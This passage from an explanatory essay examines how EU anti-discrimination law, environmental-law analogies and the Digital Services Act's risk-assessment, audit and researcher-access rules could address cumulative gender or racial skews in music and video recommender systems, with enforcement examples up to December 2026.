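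The European case Feryn, decided in 2008, shows that a court can sometimes find discrimination without an identified victim. The director of a Belgian company that installed garage doors had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters because customers didn't want them in their homes. A public equality body sued, although it couldn't name anyone the company had rejected.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the statement itself was direct discrimination in recruitment because it was likely to discourage people from applying. Countries could let equality bodies bring such cases without a named victim. Penalties still had to be effective, and could include a court order to stop the discrimination. The advocate general, who advises the Court, had said the customers' alleged preferences were irrelevant to whether the law applied.

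Feryn helps only partly with recommendation. If a music service announced that it would leave Roma musicians out of its playlists because listeners skip them, the comparison would be close. A recommender that learns from skips could produce the same playlists without any announcement, and an equality body would have to find the pattern in the company's data. The case was also about jobs, where the law clearly forbids ethnic discrimination. But the Court recognised that people may give up before anyone has refused them anything. A girl who gives up the guitar because she never sees women play it would be a victim of that kind, though her decision would be much harder to trace to one company.

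### Tools from environmental law

Smuha's proposed remedies come from environmental law because pollution raises many of the same problems. One discharge into a river may do little damage, but years of discharges can kill the fish and harm people who live far away or are not yet born. European governments therefore don't rely only on lawsuits by injured neighbours.

The first tool is public oversight. An authority must consider an environmental impact assessment before approving a project likely to have a significant environmental effect, and members of the public can comment without showing that the project would harm them personally. Smuha suggests similar assessments for AI systems that could damage societal interests, with public standards and independent audits. Before launching a new recommender, a music service might have to estimate how it would change women artists' exposure, publish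 the estimate, and explain its choice of design.

Smuha proposes that a new or existing agency gather independent information about AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. For recommendation, the agency could publish yearly figures on the exposure each service gives different groups, and on the share of users who came across no work by each group. No single company could supply complete figures, because people use several services.

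Smuha also wants the public to have procedural rights. In environmental matters, people can ask public authorities for information without giving a reason, comment on decisions, and challenge decisions that broke the rules. Smuha would apply these rights mainly to governments' use of AI, but suggests exploring them for private platforms that have become part of the public sphere. Companies would then have a reasonable interest in keeping some details secret, particularly those that would help people manipulate the rankings.

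Smuha acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Scientists can measure the chemicals in a river, but equality and the rule of law are harder to measure. Smuha proposes breaking abstract interests into parts, as existing indices of the rule of law do. Companies can count one such part, exposure, fairly easily, but measuring what people believe would require surveys. Environmental law also sometimes fails, and EU countries may disagree on how to interpret the values that regulators would protect.

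Smuha tested the proposals against the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The draft created public supervision of high-risk systems but provided for assessing each system in isolation, without considering the cumulative effects of widespread use. It also gave people no right to complain to a regulator. The final Act, adopted in 2024, added a right to complain but did not classify general cultural recommendation as high-risk.

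### Cumulative effects of lawful systems

*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), examines features that are lawful and may be harmless in any one case but gradually change what a population sees, prefers or does. The Board writes that "A single recommendation is not harmful", but that a million recommendations that push people towards the same behaviour may be.

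The analysis divides these risks into damage to the information people receive, slow changes in how they interpret it, and influence over their choices. A skew toward men in recommended music could involve all three. Listeners would see fewer female artists, come to think of music as men's work, and then choose fewer women themselves.

Kommerskollegium attributes the gap in the law partly to how institutions divide oversight. One set of authorities checks products and another supervises online services, but none has a clear mandate to manage long-term effects on society. Kommerskollegium compares this with the history of European chemicals law. Early rules dealt with particular substances and hazards but couldn't manage the risk from widespread, repeated exposure to many chemicals at once. The EU later adopted a broader system, REACH, that covers combined risks across different uses. By analogy,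 a regulator would add up slight skews across music services instead of approving each one separately.

The board wants authorities to use existing laws more fully and does not propose a new one. They would do this by treating recommender systems as a central source of risk, assessing the systems' likely effects in advance, and getting proportionate access to company data. The board also insists that officials be able to monitor and verify the effects of any new measure.

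The analysis's case for intervention is stronger in theory than in evidence. It cites large experiments in which platforms changed people's emotions and political participation, but these don't show that slight influences build up over years. It acknowledges that researchers still disagree about the size of effects such as filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what fits their existing views. It is also mainly about markets and trade, with examples such as extreme dieting videos and impulse buying, and does not examine racial or gender skews in culture.

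A government with the power to correct lawful recommendations in the name of culture might use it to promote films that flatter it or hide films that criticise it. The analysis compares the EU with China, where authorities can act against lawful content they consider socially harmful. China does this through centralised state control, which the board considers incompatible with democratic values. Rules that require companies to measure and explain a skew carry less risk of such abuse than rules that let officials choose what to recommend instead.

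### What the largest platforms must assess

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some measuring and explaining. The legal scholar Steve Peers (2026) describes special rules for platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. That is 45 million users, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2024). The European Commission designates these services, enforces the rules, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

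Article 34 of the Act requires each company to assess the systemic risks that come from the design, operation or use of its service, including how its recommender contributes to them. The company must do this at least once a year and before it introduces features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four groups of risks, and a cultural skew fits some of them better than others.

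| Risk to assess | How a cultural skew might fit |
|---|---|
| Spread of illegal content | Poorly, since the recommended works are normally lawful |
| Effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and media pluralism | Best, if the system disadvantages women or a racial minority |
| Effects on public debate, elections and public security | Possibly, if minority voices become hard to find |
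| Effects on gender-based violence, public health, children, and physical or mental well-being | Only with evidence of one of these specific harms |

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects cultural diversity, but Article 34 doesn't list it among the rights to consider. The list is not exhaustive, so a company or regulator could still include it. A claim about discrimination against women would have a firmer basis in the text than a claim about the neglect of Malian music.

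Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks a company has identified, which can include changing its recommender. It doesn't define a fair distribution of exposure. A company might respond to a gender skew with calibration, which would leave the skew in past listening unchanged.

Independent auditors check each company's compliance every year, and the company must publish its risk assessment and the audit report afterwards. This gives the public less influence than Smuha's model would, because people see the assessment only when it is finished. Auditors also lack a clear standard because, as Kommerskollegium points out, the Act sets no enforceable threshold at which gradual damage from lawful recommendations should trigger action. An auditor can more easily check that a company has considered discrimination than decide whether 25% exposure for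 women is too low.

Naming a risk in a report isn't enough to satisfy the law. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok's assessments had identified some of the problems that later led to a case against it. Investigators found that the company had not analysed them properly or introduced suitable safeguards. By the same reasoning, a company that listed discrimination by its recommender as a risk but never measured anyone's exposure would have done only part of what the law requires.

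Many cultural services are not subject to these duties. The European Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November 2026, includes YouTube, with about 417 million monthly users in the EU, but not Spotify or Netflix. The Act's platform rules cover services that distribute material their users supply, so a company that licenses its own film catalogue is largely exempt, however many viewers it has. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine on 31 August 2026. The special duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, so OpenAI should soon have to assess the risks of ChatGPT's answers, including its suggestions of what to watch or listen to.

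### What researchers can ask for

Article 40 gives researchers a way to check companies' claims. A researcher who is independent of commercial interests can apply to a national regulator for access to a very large platform's internal data. The research must help to detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or to assess what companies have done about them. A separate provision covers data that anyone can see on the platform. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X had not given researchers proper access to this data.

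Researchers could use internal data to answer questions that they can't answer with automated test accounts. A researcher might ask YouTube how often it showed each music video, to how many people, and how many of them chose it. With several years of figures, she could check whether a group's exposure had fallen faster than its share of users' searches. That would be much better evidence about a feedback loop than a simulation.

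She might not get everything she asked for. A company can object that it doesn't hold the data, or that handing them over would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator then decides. The law also doesn't supply missing labels, such as musicians' race.

Access also depends on what counts as a systemic risk. A study of discrimination has an obvious link to Article 34, but a study of whether Germans hear any West African music might need a longer justification. The researcher doesn't have to prove the harm first, because detecting risks is one of the permitted purposes.

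### Enforcement up to December 2026

Besides the fine on X, the European Commission's register lists two fines, both on shopping platforms: €200 million for Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress in July. In January the Commission also opened an investigation that covers X's recommender systems. YouTube had received only requests for information.

The case that comes closest to addressing a cumulative harm is against TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, describes how the feed shows more of whatever a user interacts with. Repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage the user's mental health. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok breached Article 34 by failing to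 assess this risk adequately and Article 35 by failing to take effective measures against it. Isola adds that the findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

The Commission is therefore willing to treat a sequence of recommendations as a risk even when the videos in it may be lawful. That removes one obstacle to a case about cultural skew. But the harm to TikTok's users builds up in the people who watch the videos, while a cultural skew affects a whole population and may mainly harm people who never saw the recommendations. A regulator would need different evidence for it, such as exposure figures for whole groups and surveys of what the public believes.

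The remedy might also be different. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that the proposed fixes would require TikTok to change how its algorithm prioritises recommendations. Breaking up long runs of similar videos could protect a vulnerable teenager without changing which creators' work users see overall. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond.

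The European Commission's latest preliminary finding, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The scams drew billions of views, but the risk was severe financial loss to individual users.

None of these findings treats a cultural skew as a systemic risk. The Commission's register doesn't give the subject of most actions, so officials may have raised the matter with a company. But Martin reports that officials called the TikTok findings the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender and, as far as they knew, the first enforcement action of its kind worldwide. So probably no authority had already challenged such a platform because its recommender neglected women, racial minorities or non-Western work.
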